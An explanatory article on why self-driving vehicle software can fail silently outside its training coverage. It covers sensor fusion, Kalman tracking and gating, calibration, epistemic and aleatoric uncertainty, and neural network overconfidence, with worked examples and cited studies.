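# Silent failures of perception and planning in self-driving vehicles outside their training coverage

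## What is a silent failure in a self-driving vehicle?

A silent failure in a self-driving vehicle is a safety-relevant error that occurs without the system reporting a fault, showing low confidence or giving a warning in time to act, so the vehicle keeps driving as normal. A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software uses data from cameras and other sensors to estimate what is around the vehicle, predicts how those things will move, and picks a path. Most of these estimates come with a probability, such as a 93% chance that a shape ahead is a pedestrian.

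Much of the software consists of neural networks, which engineers fit to recorded examples instead of writing rules by hand. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists overconfidence, in which a network gives a wrong output a high confidence score, among the basic difficulties with such networks. Engineers therefore cannot detect failures from the score alone.

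### One object on its way through the software

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a sequence of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. In this sequence, called the pipeline, each module works on the output of the one before it. Suppose a person is pushing a loaded cart across an unlit road at night, 60 metres ahead of an approaching car. The figures in this example are invented, but the kinds of quantity are typical.

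The sensors supply raw measurements. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a robotaxi company's account of its own design, describes what each sensor contributes. Lidar times laser pulses to measure three-dimensional shape. Cameras pick up signs and traffic-light colours, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. On the dark road, the camera records a few dim pixels, the lidar records a cluster of points from the cart and the person's legs, and the radar picks up an echo from the cart's metal frame. Sensor fusion then combines these measurements, matching each lidar point with the pixel that shows the same surface.

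Detection turns the cluster into an object. A neural network outputs a box around it and a score for each category on a fixed list, say 0.60 for cyclist, 0.25 for pedestrian and 0.15 for other. "Person with cart" is probably not on the list. The scores may change a tenth of a second later. For example, the software in an Uber test vehicle kept changing a pedestrian's class before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

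Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object. In *New perception architecture*, a discussion among developers of open-source robot software, one contributor quotes a distinction between detected and tracked objects. A detected object has appeared in at least one frame, and only its position and shape count as valid. A tracked object has matching detections in several frames, so its velocity and acceleration should be valid too. The tracker outputs a position and a velocity, each with a covariance, a small table of numbers that gives the likely size of the errors in each direction and how those errors vary together. For the cart, the position might be 60 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left, give or take half a metre lengthwise and 20 centimetres sideways.

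Prediction produces a set of possible future paths, each with a weight. For an object labelled as a cyclist, the weights might be 0.75 for riding on along the road, 0.15 for crossing the car's lane and 0.10 for stopping. Planning then selects a trajectory for the car, which is a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. With those weights, the best-scoring trajectory may well continue at nearly the same speed. Control converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

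Real interfaces look much like this. The Autoware Foundation, which maintains open-source driving software, publishes the message format its perception module uses to send objects to the planner. For each object, the message contains the probability that it exists, a list of classes with a probability for each, its position, velocity and acceleration with their covariances, and up to ten predicted paths, each with a confidence. All of these fields can hold plausible numbers when the label is wrong, and none records how far the object was from anything in the training data.

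In the cart example, the error starts in one class score, and every later module works correctly from that wrong input. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and a possible collision. This happens partly because the modules exchange so little information. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which presents a network for joint detection and forecasting, notes that modular interfaces often pass on only selected descriptors such as position, velocity and acceleration. In the cart example, the planner never receives the pixels that showed two walking legs.

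### Modular and end-to-end designs

An end-to-end network replaces the chain of separate modules with one learned mapping from sensor data to a trajectory, or directly to steering and braking. Training uses the error in the final driving output to adjust every layer of the network. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI software at Tesla, says in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that the training signal in the company's system runs from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the same approach.

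Such a network does not have to classify a road user as a cyclist or a pedestrian. It might have learned to slow for anything that drifts towards its lane, including a cart. But if it fails to slow, engineers may have no class score or predicted path to inspect afterwards.

The two designs are closer in practice than they sound. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call "end-to-end" an overloaded term. Many systems with that label still contain explicit objects, maps of occupied space or safety filters, and they count as end-to-end because training links those parts to the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar mix, in which a model trained end to end still outputs objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. Waymo says that pure end-to-end systems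 risk failures nobody can explain, though Axios points out that the company has a commercial interest in saying so, because stricter safety standards favour the firm with the longest testing record. In *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Understanding AI compares Waymo, Tesla and Wayve and suspects that the real differences are smaller than either side admits.

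Both designs can fail silently because they learn from examples and can encounter something those examples didn't include. An extra checking layer helps only to the extent that it has independent information. If it checks the trajectory against the same object list in which the cart was mislabelled, the trajectory will still pass.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. In the summary chart from SAE (2021), features up to Level 2 are driver support: the person in the driver's seat must supervise constantly and steer or brake whenever safety requires it. From Level 3 upwards, the feature itself drives. At Level 3 the person must take over when the feature requests it, while features at Levels 4 and 5 never make this request. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also separates driver assistance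 at Levels 1 and 2 from "automated driving systems" at Levels 3 to 5, which can perform the entire driving task. The first global regulations for automated driving, adopted by a United Nations forum in June 2026, make the same distinction and do not cover assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Levels describe individual features, so one car may offer features at several levels.

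The level of automation determines who can catch an error. With a Level 2 feature, an attentive driver may notice the cart and brake, although nothing in the car prompts them to. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, argue that failures without a takeover request are probably more common at this level than failures with one, though most research on handing control back to drivers has dealt with requests. A person using a Level 3 feature waits for a takeover request, which does not come in a silent failure. A driverless taxi has nobody ready at the wheel, so the vehicle's own safeguards have to catch the error.

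### Errors and alarms

An error may occur or not, and an alarm may sound or not, which gives four outcomes for the car approaching the cart.

| | Alarm in time | No alarm in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-relevant error** | Announced failure: the software mislabels the cart, but a warning sounds or the car starts a safe stop | Silent failure: the software mislabels the cart and the car keeps its speed |
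| **No such error** | False alarm: the software handles the cart correctly, and the car brakes hard or calls for help anyway | Normal operation: the car slows and lets the person cross |

A failure also counts as silent if the alarm comes too late for the car to stop. A car at 50 km/h that reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. If the alarm comes when the cart is 15 metres away, the failure is silent even if the log later shows an alarm.

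The table also suggests why more sensitive alarms can't eliminate silent failures. A safety monitor, a component that watches the driving system at run time and can raise an alarm or trigger a safe response, generally has a threshold for doing so. Lowering the threshold moves cases from right to left in both rows, so the car catches more errors but also stops unnecessarily more often.

Published definitions of silent failure differ in scope. Wang and colleagues limit the term to Level 2 driving, for cases where the software misses a hazard or plans a path that conflicts with it, and issues no takeover request. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) also covers robots and drones, and includes any case in which a machine acts with apparent confidence on a picture of its surroundings that is wrong, incomplete or physically impossible. The paper's formal definition even includes actions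 that turned out to be safe, if the system approved them on insufficient evidence. The table above would count those actions as normal operation, so a developer's long record without crashes can include silent failures of this kind.

### Inside the permitted conditions, outside the training data

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer declares that the system may drive. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

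Training coverage is the range of situations that the training examples represent well enough for a model's outputs to be dependable. It depends on the data, so declaring a wider range does not extend it. The model boundary consists of the edge of this coverage and the limits of the assumptions designers built in, such as that cyclists follow the lane.

An ODD might cover city streets by day and night, dry or in light rain, at up to 70 km/h, with pedestrians present. The encounter with the person pushing the cart meets all of these conditions. If the training recordings contain thousands of ordinary pedestrians and cyclists but only a handful of people pushing carts in the dark, the car is inside its ODD but outside its training coverage.

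In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use a traffic-sign detector for the European market to illustrate the mismatch between a system's operational design domain (ODD) and its training coverage. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never have learned the sign because it appears in very few training images. Training can also fail to fit a particular sign even when the images were available and similar cases were well covered. A car can check parts of its ODD with a map and a clock, but it has no comparable instrument for checking training coverage. Even for the ODD, Hodge and colleagues caution that recognising a departure is not simple in complex surroundings.

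Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike anything drawn from the process that produced the training data. Ferreira and colleagues relay the clear example of a dog crossing a road in front of a network that has no category for dogs and so cannot give a right answer. They also warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "dangerous". A model may handle an unfamiliar scene well or fail on a familiar one.

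### What the probabilities mean

Calibration measures how far a detector's stated probabilities can be trusted by comparing them with observed frequencies. If a calibrated detector labels 10,000 objects "cyclist" at 90% confidence, about 9,000 of them are cyclists. Because calibration describes the whole set, it can hide consistent errors on a small group within it. The detector would still be calibrated overall if its 1,000 mistakes included all 40 people who were pushing carts at night.

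Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a driver waiting at a junction without signalling may turn left or right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and relevant training data could reduce it. For example, more night recordings of carts would help a detector trained on only a few.

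A common way to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. If each network gives 50% to "pedestrian", the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If half give nearly 100% and half nearly 0%, their disagreement counts as epistemic. If all of them give 99% to "cyclist" for the person with the cart, the failure is silent because both estimates are close to zero.

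Researchers disagree about how cleanly aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, note that neither has a universally accepted definition. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the usual division is incomplete. It constructs a case in which the outcome has no randomness, yet no amount of the kind of data met in deployment reduces the uncertainty, while a single observation of another kind removes it entirely. A rough equivalent on the road would be two surfaces that look identical to a camera in the dark. More camera footage would never distinguish them, but one lidar return might. Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic therefore depends heavily on what "relevant" means in the definition.

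The evidence is mixed on whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated in practice. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports earlier findings that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are about as good at flagging OOD inputs as estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which ought to be much better at it, and concludes that no exact split is possible. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains the two estimates through separate parts of a network against separate targets, and finds a much weaker correlation between them on five benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy. This makes the estimates more useful, but it does not answer the objection about definitions. For a car, it is safer to treat a high value of either kind as a reason for caution, and not to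 take two low values as proof that the model was trained on anything like the cart.

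## How do sensor fusion and tracking turn measurements into probabilities?

Before the software can label the person with the cart, it has to work out whether something is standing on that piece of road, and where. One lidar return or a few dim pixels are weak evidence, so fusion and tracking combine many such readings. As readings accumulate, the probabilities move closer to 0 or 1. The arithmetic is correct if the sensor errors are independent, but on real roads they often aren't.

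### Adding up evidence in an occupancy grid

An occupancy grid divides the ground around the car into small cells and stores, for each cell, the probability that something occupies it. Take one cell and a series of readings z₁ to zₙ that bear on it. Bayes' rule gives the odds of "occupied" against "free":

P(occupied | z₁…zₙ) / P(free | z₁…zₙ) = [P(occupied) / P(free)] × [P(z₁…zₙ | occupied) / P(z₁…zₙ | free)]

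The last bracket is the awkward one, because it needs the probability of the whole set of readings at once. Engineers simplify it by assuming conditional independence: given the true state of the cell, the error in one reading carries no information about the error in another. The bracket then splits into a product with one factor per reading, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Each factor equals the odds that the single reading would give by itself, divided by the prior odds. With L for the logarithm of the odds, the update becomes:

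L(new) = L(old) + L(this reading alone) − L(prior)

Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) report in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* that three widely used open-source robot mapping programs apply this rule by default.

If the prior is even, L(prior) is zero. A sensor reading of 0.2 for "occupied" gives odds of 1 to 4, whose logarithm is −1.39. If two sensors each give this reading, the logarithms sum to −2.77, which means odds of 1 to 16, or a probability of about 0.06. Ten such readings sum to −13.9, which means a probability below one in a million.

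The ten readings might instead share a cause, for example if one obstacle in twenty is so dark that the lidar never gets a return from it. If a free cell never produces a return either, a single empty reading can still justify a 0.2 probability that the cell is occupied. But ten empty readings in a row cannot push that probability below about 0.048, because a dark obstacle would certainly produce all ten. The additive rule gives a probability that is too low by a factor of about 50,000, and it stores the same number for a cell that really is free.

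*Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) labels the independence assumption "incorrect" when it derives the rule. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) shows an extreme case with sonar. Some pulses never return directly to the sensor, but the grid counts each of them as evidence of free space, so several walls are missing from the finished map.

Developers limit the sum. Berlenko and Krinkin give ±10 as a common limit for L, which keeps every probability between about 0.000045 and 0.999955. In the dark-surface example, L reaches the limit at the eighth reading, and the resulting probability is still a thousand times too small.

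Another option is to store ignorance separately. Instead of using a single probability, belief functions split each cell's belief between "occupied", "free" and "unknown", so a cell that no sensor has seen looks different from one with evenly balanced evidence. But the standard rule for combining belief functions also assumes independent evidence, and Berlenko and Krinkin prove that the "unknown" share shrinks with every informative reading. By their conversion, one reading of 0.2 leaves 0.4 on "unknown", and ten of them leave 0.0001. The ten readings from the dark surface would therefore remove almost all of the "unknown" share as well as the obstacle.

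### Following an object with a Kalman filter

A grid cell has no speed. To follow a moving object, the tracker commonly uses a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting where the object will be and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. For one quantity, such as the distance to the cart, let P be the variance of the prediction (the expected squared error) and R the variance of the sensor. The correction takes four steps:

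- innovation = reading − prediction
- gain K = P / (P + R)
- new estimate = prediction + K × innovation
- new variance = (1 − K) × P

If the prediction variance P and the measurement variance R are both 1 square metre, the Kalman gain K is 0.5 and the new variance is 0.5 square metres. A reading that matches the prediction leaves the estimate unchanged, while a reading 2 metres away moves it by 1 metre. The new variance is the same in both cases because its formula does not include the reading. A planner therefore cannot tell from the variance alone whether the reading matched the prediction. The reported variance describes how accurate the estimate should be if P, R and the motion model are right.

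The tracker discards readings that are too far from its prediction, treating them as clutter. Before the update, it computes the normalised innovation squared (NIS), which is the squared innovation divided by P + R. In a correct filter for a single quantity, the NIS exceeds 6.63 only once in a hundred readings, so 6.63 serves as a 99% gate. A reading 10 metres from the prediction has an NIS of 100 / 2 = 50, so the tracker discards it.

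Rejecting such a reading is often right, since radar in particular produces ghost echoes. But the prediction could be wrong instead, and gating rejects the reading either way. Overconfidence makes this worse by narrowing the gate, so the tracker rejects more of the readings that could correct a wrong position. With P and R at 1, the gate admits readings up to 3.6 metres from the prediction. If the filter wrongly sets both to 0.1, it admits only those within about 1.2 metres.

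What happens next depends on bookkeeping. In the scheme that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe, a track without a matching reading coasts on its motion model while its covariance grows and a survival score falls, until the tracker deletes it. The rejected reading may start a new track, which typically needs several hits within a set number of frames before it counts. With three hits at ten frames a second, a car at 50 km/h covers almost 3 metres between the first hit and the third, and the new track begins without the old one's history. (At Tempe the software lost a pedestrian's tracking history for another reason, a change of class.)

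Some trackers use joint probabilistic data association, also covered in the textbook, which weighs all the readings inside the gate instead of picking one and adds the spread between them to the covariance. Two plausible readings on opposite sides of the prediction therefore increase the reported uncertainty, but a reading outside the gate still has no effect.

### Testing whether the covariance is honest

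The NIS also works as a running check on the filter. If P, R and the motion model are right, its average equals the number of quantities measured, which is 1 for a single quantity and 2 for a position on the ground. A higher average means that readings tend to fall farther from the predictions than P and R imply. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, heat slowly shifts the alignment between a platform's camera and lidar, and the camera's NIS rises over several weeks. The check can also reveal a wrong timestamp or a noise setting that is too low. When rain makes the camera's readings fail the gate, the software can raise the camera's R to give radar more weight until the rain stops.

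A second test, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), replaces the innovation with the actual error of the estimate and divides by the covariance the filter reports. It is more relevant to silent failures because it checks the covariance that the rest of the pipeline receives. But it requires the object's true position, which is often unavailable, as *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) points out. Developers can run the test in simulation or on a test track, but a car in traffic generally has only the NIS.

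Gating makes the NIS a weaker check because it removes the largest innovations before the average is computed. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the effect for a filter whose assumptions all hold. For a two-dimensional position and a 95% gate, the average NIS of the accepted readings is 1.685, instead of the 2 expected without gating. If the tracker also picks the nearest of two candidate readings, the average drops to about 0.91. An average of 2 after gating is therefore a sign that the filter is overconfident.

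Tuning can turn this bias into a real error. In 1,200 simulated tracking runs of 120 steps each, Or let the filter adjust its own noise setting until the accepted NIS approached the textbook value. The filter settled on a sensor variance of 0.797 times the true one. It then rejected more valid readings, and its NEES averaged 4.96 where 4 would be correct. When Or used the gated average as the target instead, the setting rose to 1.04 times the true variance and the NEES fell to 4.40, so the filter was still somewhat overconfident.

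The two tests can give opposite results. A simulated drone tracker in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) had an average NIS of 0.55 against an expected 3, which suggests that it overestimated its uncertainty. Yet its position estimates were overconfident. No noise setting could fix both problems, because they came from effects that a two-dimensional filter cannot represent.

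A constant error is even harder to catch. If a lidar reports every object 1 metre too far to the left, the track also settles 1 metre too far to the left, so predictions and readings agree and the NIS stays normal. The NIS also doesn't cover the class label, so it would look normal for the cart that the software labels a cyclist, and it doesn't cover objects that never became tracks.

### Combining estimates whose errors may be related

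Many vehicles combine tracks as well as raw readings. Suppose the camera tracker and the radar tracker each report the cart's distance with a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the combined variance is 0.5. But their errors may be correlated, because both trackers use the same map or the same estimate of the car's own motion, or because one already includes the other's data. If the errors are identical, the true variance is still 1.

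Covariance intersection is a way to combine such estimates without knowing the correlation. It takes a weighted average of the inverse covariances, where the independent rule would add them:

1 / P(combined) = w / P₁ + (1 − w) / P₂, with w between 0 and 1

For the two tracks with variance 1, the resulting variance is 1 whatever the weight. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through this case and attributes the lost precision to not knowing the correlation.

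In two dimensions, covariance intersection can still give a more balanced estimate than either track alone. If the radar track has a variance of 1 lengthwise and 4 sideways, and the camera track has the reverse, equal weights give a variance of 1.6 in both directions. Assuming independence would give 0.8. If the errors really are independent, covariance intersection loses half the precision, and the wider uncertainty regions can make a car brake for objects well clear of its path. *State Estimation* (2026) calls such results pessimistic because the method cannot use any independent information in the sources.

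Covariance intersection guarantees a large enough combined covariance only if each input covariance was large enough to begin with, according to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023). The method stops the software from counting the same evidence twice, but it can't correct a track that was already overconfident.

### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Designers also choose where in the pipeline to combine the sensor data. Early fusion combines raw measurements, for example by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. This keeps all the evidence but requires exact timing and alignment. An error of one degree in the camera's mounting angle shifts a point 60 metres away by about a metre, enough to put the cart's lidar points on the wrong pixels.

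Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data, then combines the resulting boxes or tracks. This needs little bandwidth, and engineers can see which sensor found what, but the detectors discard weak evidence before it can be combined. Suppose one cell in a hundred holds an object, and the camera and the lidar each raise that probability to 30% for a given cell. If both detectors report only what exceeds 50%, neither reports anything. Combining the evidence before applying the threshold would have given 95%, provided the errors were independent.

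Feature-level fusion is intermediate between the two. A neural network for each sensor converts its data into learned features, usually on a bird's-eye-view grid, and another network combines the grids. Gammelli and colleagues recommend it as the default within a single vehicle. It has no explicit independence assumption, R or gate. The network learns from examples how much to rely on each sensor, so the weighting also has training coverage, and a degraded sensor can produce data outside that coverage.

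### Learned fusion with a failing sensor

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested this in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* by simulating faults in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. The table compares BEVFusion-MIT, an established camera-lidar network, with and without their own method, Grace-BEV.

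| Condition | BEVFusion-MIT | With Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| All six cameras lost | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Lidar returns missing from objects, rate 0.5 | 34.3 | 59.9 |
| Lidar lost completely | 0.0 | 32.8 |

With the lidar removed (bottom row), the fused network scored zero, even though the cameras still provided enough information for a camera-only detector to score 32.6. Six other fusion networks without special training for sensor loss scored 0.0 or 0.1. They had learned to rely on lidar geometry, and their training had included nothing like an empty lidar grid.

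Grace-BEV adds a camera path that does not depend on lidar and trains the combined network with one sensor or the other missing half the time. Dropping sensors during training was not enough by itself, because the original network trained this way scored only 12.1 without lidar, and its score with all sensors working fell to 56.1.

Hardware can easily detect a dead lidar. The row with missing returns is closer to a silent failure, because the lidar still works but the objects fail to reflect its pulses. The mAP score does not measure whether a network's confidence fell along with its accuracy, so these results establish that the networks made errors, but not whether those errors were silent.

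The sensor that matters most depends on the design. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) trained camera-lidar models on clean data, tested them on corrupted data, and found that lidar corruption hurt every model more than camera corruption did. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou and Wu (2026) deliberately disturbed the inputs of five camera-radar algorithms. Moderate disturbances of the camera image severely reduced performance, while the radar disturbances they tried did much less damage. In both pairings the network depends heavily on one sensor, so the other is a weaker backup than one would expect from a vehicle with two sensors.

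Results in real bad weather are similar. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) used K-Radar, a set of 58 recorded drives with camera, lidar and radar. Snow, rain or fog covered the whole camera image in 9 drives and part of it in 28. Adding the camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made detection worse. The researchers then used labels for how clean each image was to train a map that estimates how far to rely on each pixel. This raised average precision for cars by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone. Maps that the network learned only from its detection errors, without those labels, could reduce accuracy.

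A trained network produces reliability estimates of this kind, and *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that each estimate is only as general as the network behind it. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the average weight on the lidar-guided path fell only from 0.81 to 0.49 when the lidar delivered no data, and they caution that the weight is not a calibrated measure of sensor reliability. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) reports that its weighting saturates when a signal disappears entirely, and suggests a separate sensor-health signal. Ranking these methods would be unwise because, as *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes, the papers differ in how they corrupt the data and how severely.

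### Do different sensors expose errors or add confusion?

Using different kinds of sensors helps because their errors are more likely to be independent. Lidar and radar use very different wavelengths, so a surface too dark for one may reflect the other well. In the earlier example of a cell with ten empty lidar readings, suppose the radar picks up one echo that by itself gives a probability of 0.9 for "occupied". If the software allows for dark obstacles, the probability rises from 0.048 to 0.31, which is high enough to justify slowing down. Under the simple additive rule, it rises only from one in a million to about nine in a million, so the fused probability hides the lidar error that the radar detected.

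Critics of combining different sensors argue that when two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. This argument was one reason Tesla moved to cameras alone. Suppose each of two sensors misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, independently of the other. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes needlessly in about 2% of clear scenes. A car that brakes only when both report one misses about 2% of obstacles and brakes needlessly in 0.01% of clear scenes. Adding a third such sensor and taking a majority vote lowers both rates to about 0.03%. The vote doesn't help when one cause blinds all three sensors. If heavy snow does this in 0.1% of encounters with obstacles, the car misses at least 0.1% of obstacles.

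Zhang and colleagues' results in simulated weather support both sides. In the darkest night setting, BEVFusion-MIT scored 62.1, against 56.3 for a lidar-only detector and 2.0 for a camera-only one. In the second-heaviest snow, which corrupted both sensors, it scored 7.0 and the lidar-only detector 11.9. The camera appears to have hurt performance there, although the two detectors also differ in other ways. With Grace-BEV, the fused network scored 12.1 in the same snow. So the confusion is real, but much of it seems to come from how the sensors are combined, and better methods reduce it. Removing a sensor would not make the remaining one right, and the car would lose the disagreement between sensors, which is one of the few signs of error it can observe without knowing the truth.

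That sign is useful only if the car reads it before fusion merges the evidence into one number. Gammelli and colleagues suggest keeping a separate early path where the safety case demands it, such as emergency braking that works from raw radar. Such a path could stop the car for the echo from the cart's metal frame regardless of what the fused picture contained, but it would also stop for some harmless metal objects.

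## Why can a trained network be confident about, or blind to, what it never learned?

Fusion and tracking estimate where something is and how it moves. A neural network labels it, and in many designs the same network determines whether there is an object to track. That network may label the person with the cart as a cyclist, with a high confidence score, or it may output no object. These failures have different causes, and most methods for catching a wrong label cannot catch a missing object.

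### Softmax and its closed list of classes

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Softmax converts logits of 2.00 for cyclist, 1.12 for pedestrian and 0.61 for other into the probabilities from the cart example, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total, so the probabilities sum to one even when no class on the list fits the input. An "other" class only partly solves this, because the network learns that class from examples too, perhaps of trailers and animals, and a cart may look more like a bicycle than like any of those.

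The division also removes information about how high or low the logits are overall. If all three logits fall by 10, to −8.00, −8.88 and −9.39, the probabilities stay the same. Very low logits might mean that the image matched no class well, so some monitors use the raw logits instead of the probabilities.

Many newer detectors score each class independently instead of using softmax, so all the scores can be low at once. But an unfamiliar object that resembles a cyclist can still get a high cyclist score, and detectors usually omit an object from their output if all its scores are low.

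Training pushes the scores towards the extremes. The usual loss for one example is −ln P(correct class), which is 0.47 at a probability of 62% and 0.007 at 99.3%. Widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others therefore lowers the loss even after the network has picked the right class. The loss has no term for objects missing from the training data. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) calls this a closed-world assumption, and attributes overconfidence on out-of-distribution data to decision boundaries that are not conservative enough.

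### Why confidence can grow with distance from the data

High scores would matter less if they fell as inputs became less familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks the opposite eventually happens. These networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof follows one input while someone multiplies all its numbers by a growing factor:

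1. ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each logit is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant.
2. The regions are convex, so the growing input cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one region for good.
3. Inside that region, the gap between two logits grows in proportion to the factor, apart from a constant. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

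The result holds for almost every starting input if no two classes have identical weights in the last region. The table shows the effect for two classes in the simplest case, where the constants are zero and the input stays in one region throughout. The last column applies temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides every logit by a fixed number T, here 2.

| Input multiplied by | Gap between logits | Confidence | Confidence with T = 2 |
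|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 92% |
| 100 | 50 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The correction, like any other fixed T, delays the rise but doesn't prevent it. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the effect. They contrast ReLU networks with an older type, the radial basis function network, whose units respond to how close an input is to stored training examples. Far from all the examples, this network's logits all approach zero, so with three classes each probability approaches one third.

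### How much of this applies to camera images

The theorem alone cannot explain errors on the road. A camera pixel has a maximum value, so multiplying an image's brightness by ten turns much of it white instead of moving it ever farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the theorem does not directly apply to images. A person pushing a cart is also not a scaled-up version of anything in the training set. In addition, many current detectors contain attention layers, which are not piecewise linear.

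Hein and colleagues therefore tested noise images within the valid range of pixel values. They trained classifiers on four sets of small images, scaled random noise until each classifier reached 99.9% confidence, and then clipped the pixels back to valid values. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped noise images still received more than 95% confidence.

Cameras rarely record such noise, and the effect was milder on real pictures. One network had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include cars, cats and ships. Its average confidence in its top choice was 95% on new pictures of those classes, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 76% on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures from different classes. These drops were too small to separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, and a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

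Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, including the most misleading images they could find near each one. Its confidence on house numbers dropped from 80% to 26%, but its confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 76%. Training on inputs far from the original training data seems to do little to lower confidence on unfamiliar things that look like familiar ones, such as a person with a cart, who looks a lot like a cyclist.

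A more direct explanation for such errors is that the network discards the details that would distinguish the unfamiliar object. If everyone beside a pair of wheels in the training data is a cyclist, the network can label them correctly from the wheels alone. Also recording whether the person is sitting or walking would not make those labels more accurate.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, measured where in a detector this information disappears. At each layer, they computed each detected object's distance from the known classes and tested how well that distance separated unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. They scored the separation by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar object lies farther from the known classes than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores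 1.

For a Faster R-CNN detector trained on 20 everyday classes, the AUROC was 0.93 at the last general-purpose layer. It fell to 0.60 in the first layer of the part that assigns classes and recovered only to 0.77 at the logits. For a version trained on driving footage, the AUROC fell from 0.96 at the same general-purpose layer to 0.84 at the logits. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe a horse with 96% confidence, although a score from the earlier layer placed the giraffe in the lowest 0.2% of familiar objects of similar size. The network contained evidence that the object was unfamiliar, but its class score did not reflect it.

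### Calibration when conditions change

Overconfidence also occurs with familiar classes, especially in bad conditions. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident even on familiar data, and that temperature scaling largely corrected this. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on increasingly distorted inputs. Calibration worsened as distortion grew, corrections fitted to clean data did not carry over to distorted inputs, and ensembles of networks did best. Both studies tested the classification of whole inputs, so they established the problem but did not measure it for driving.

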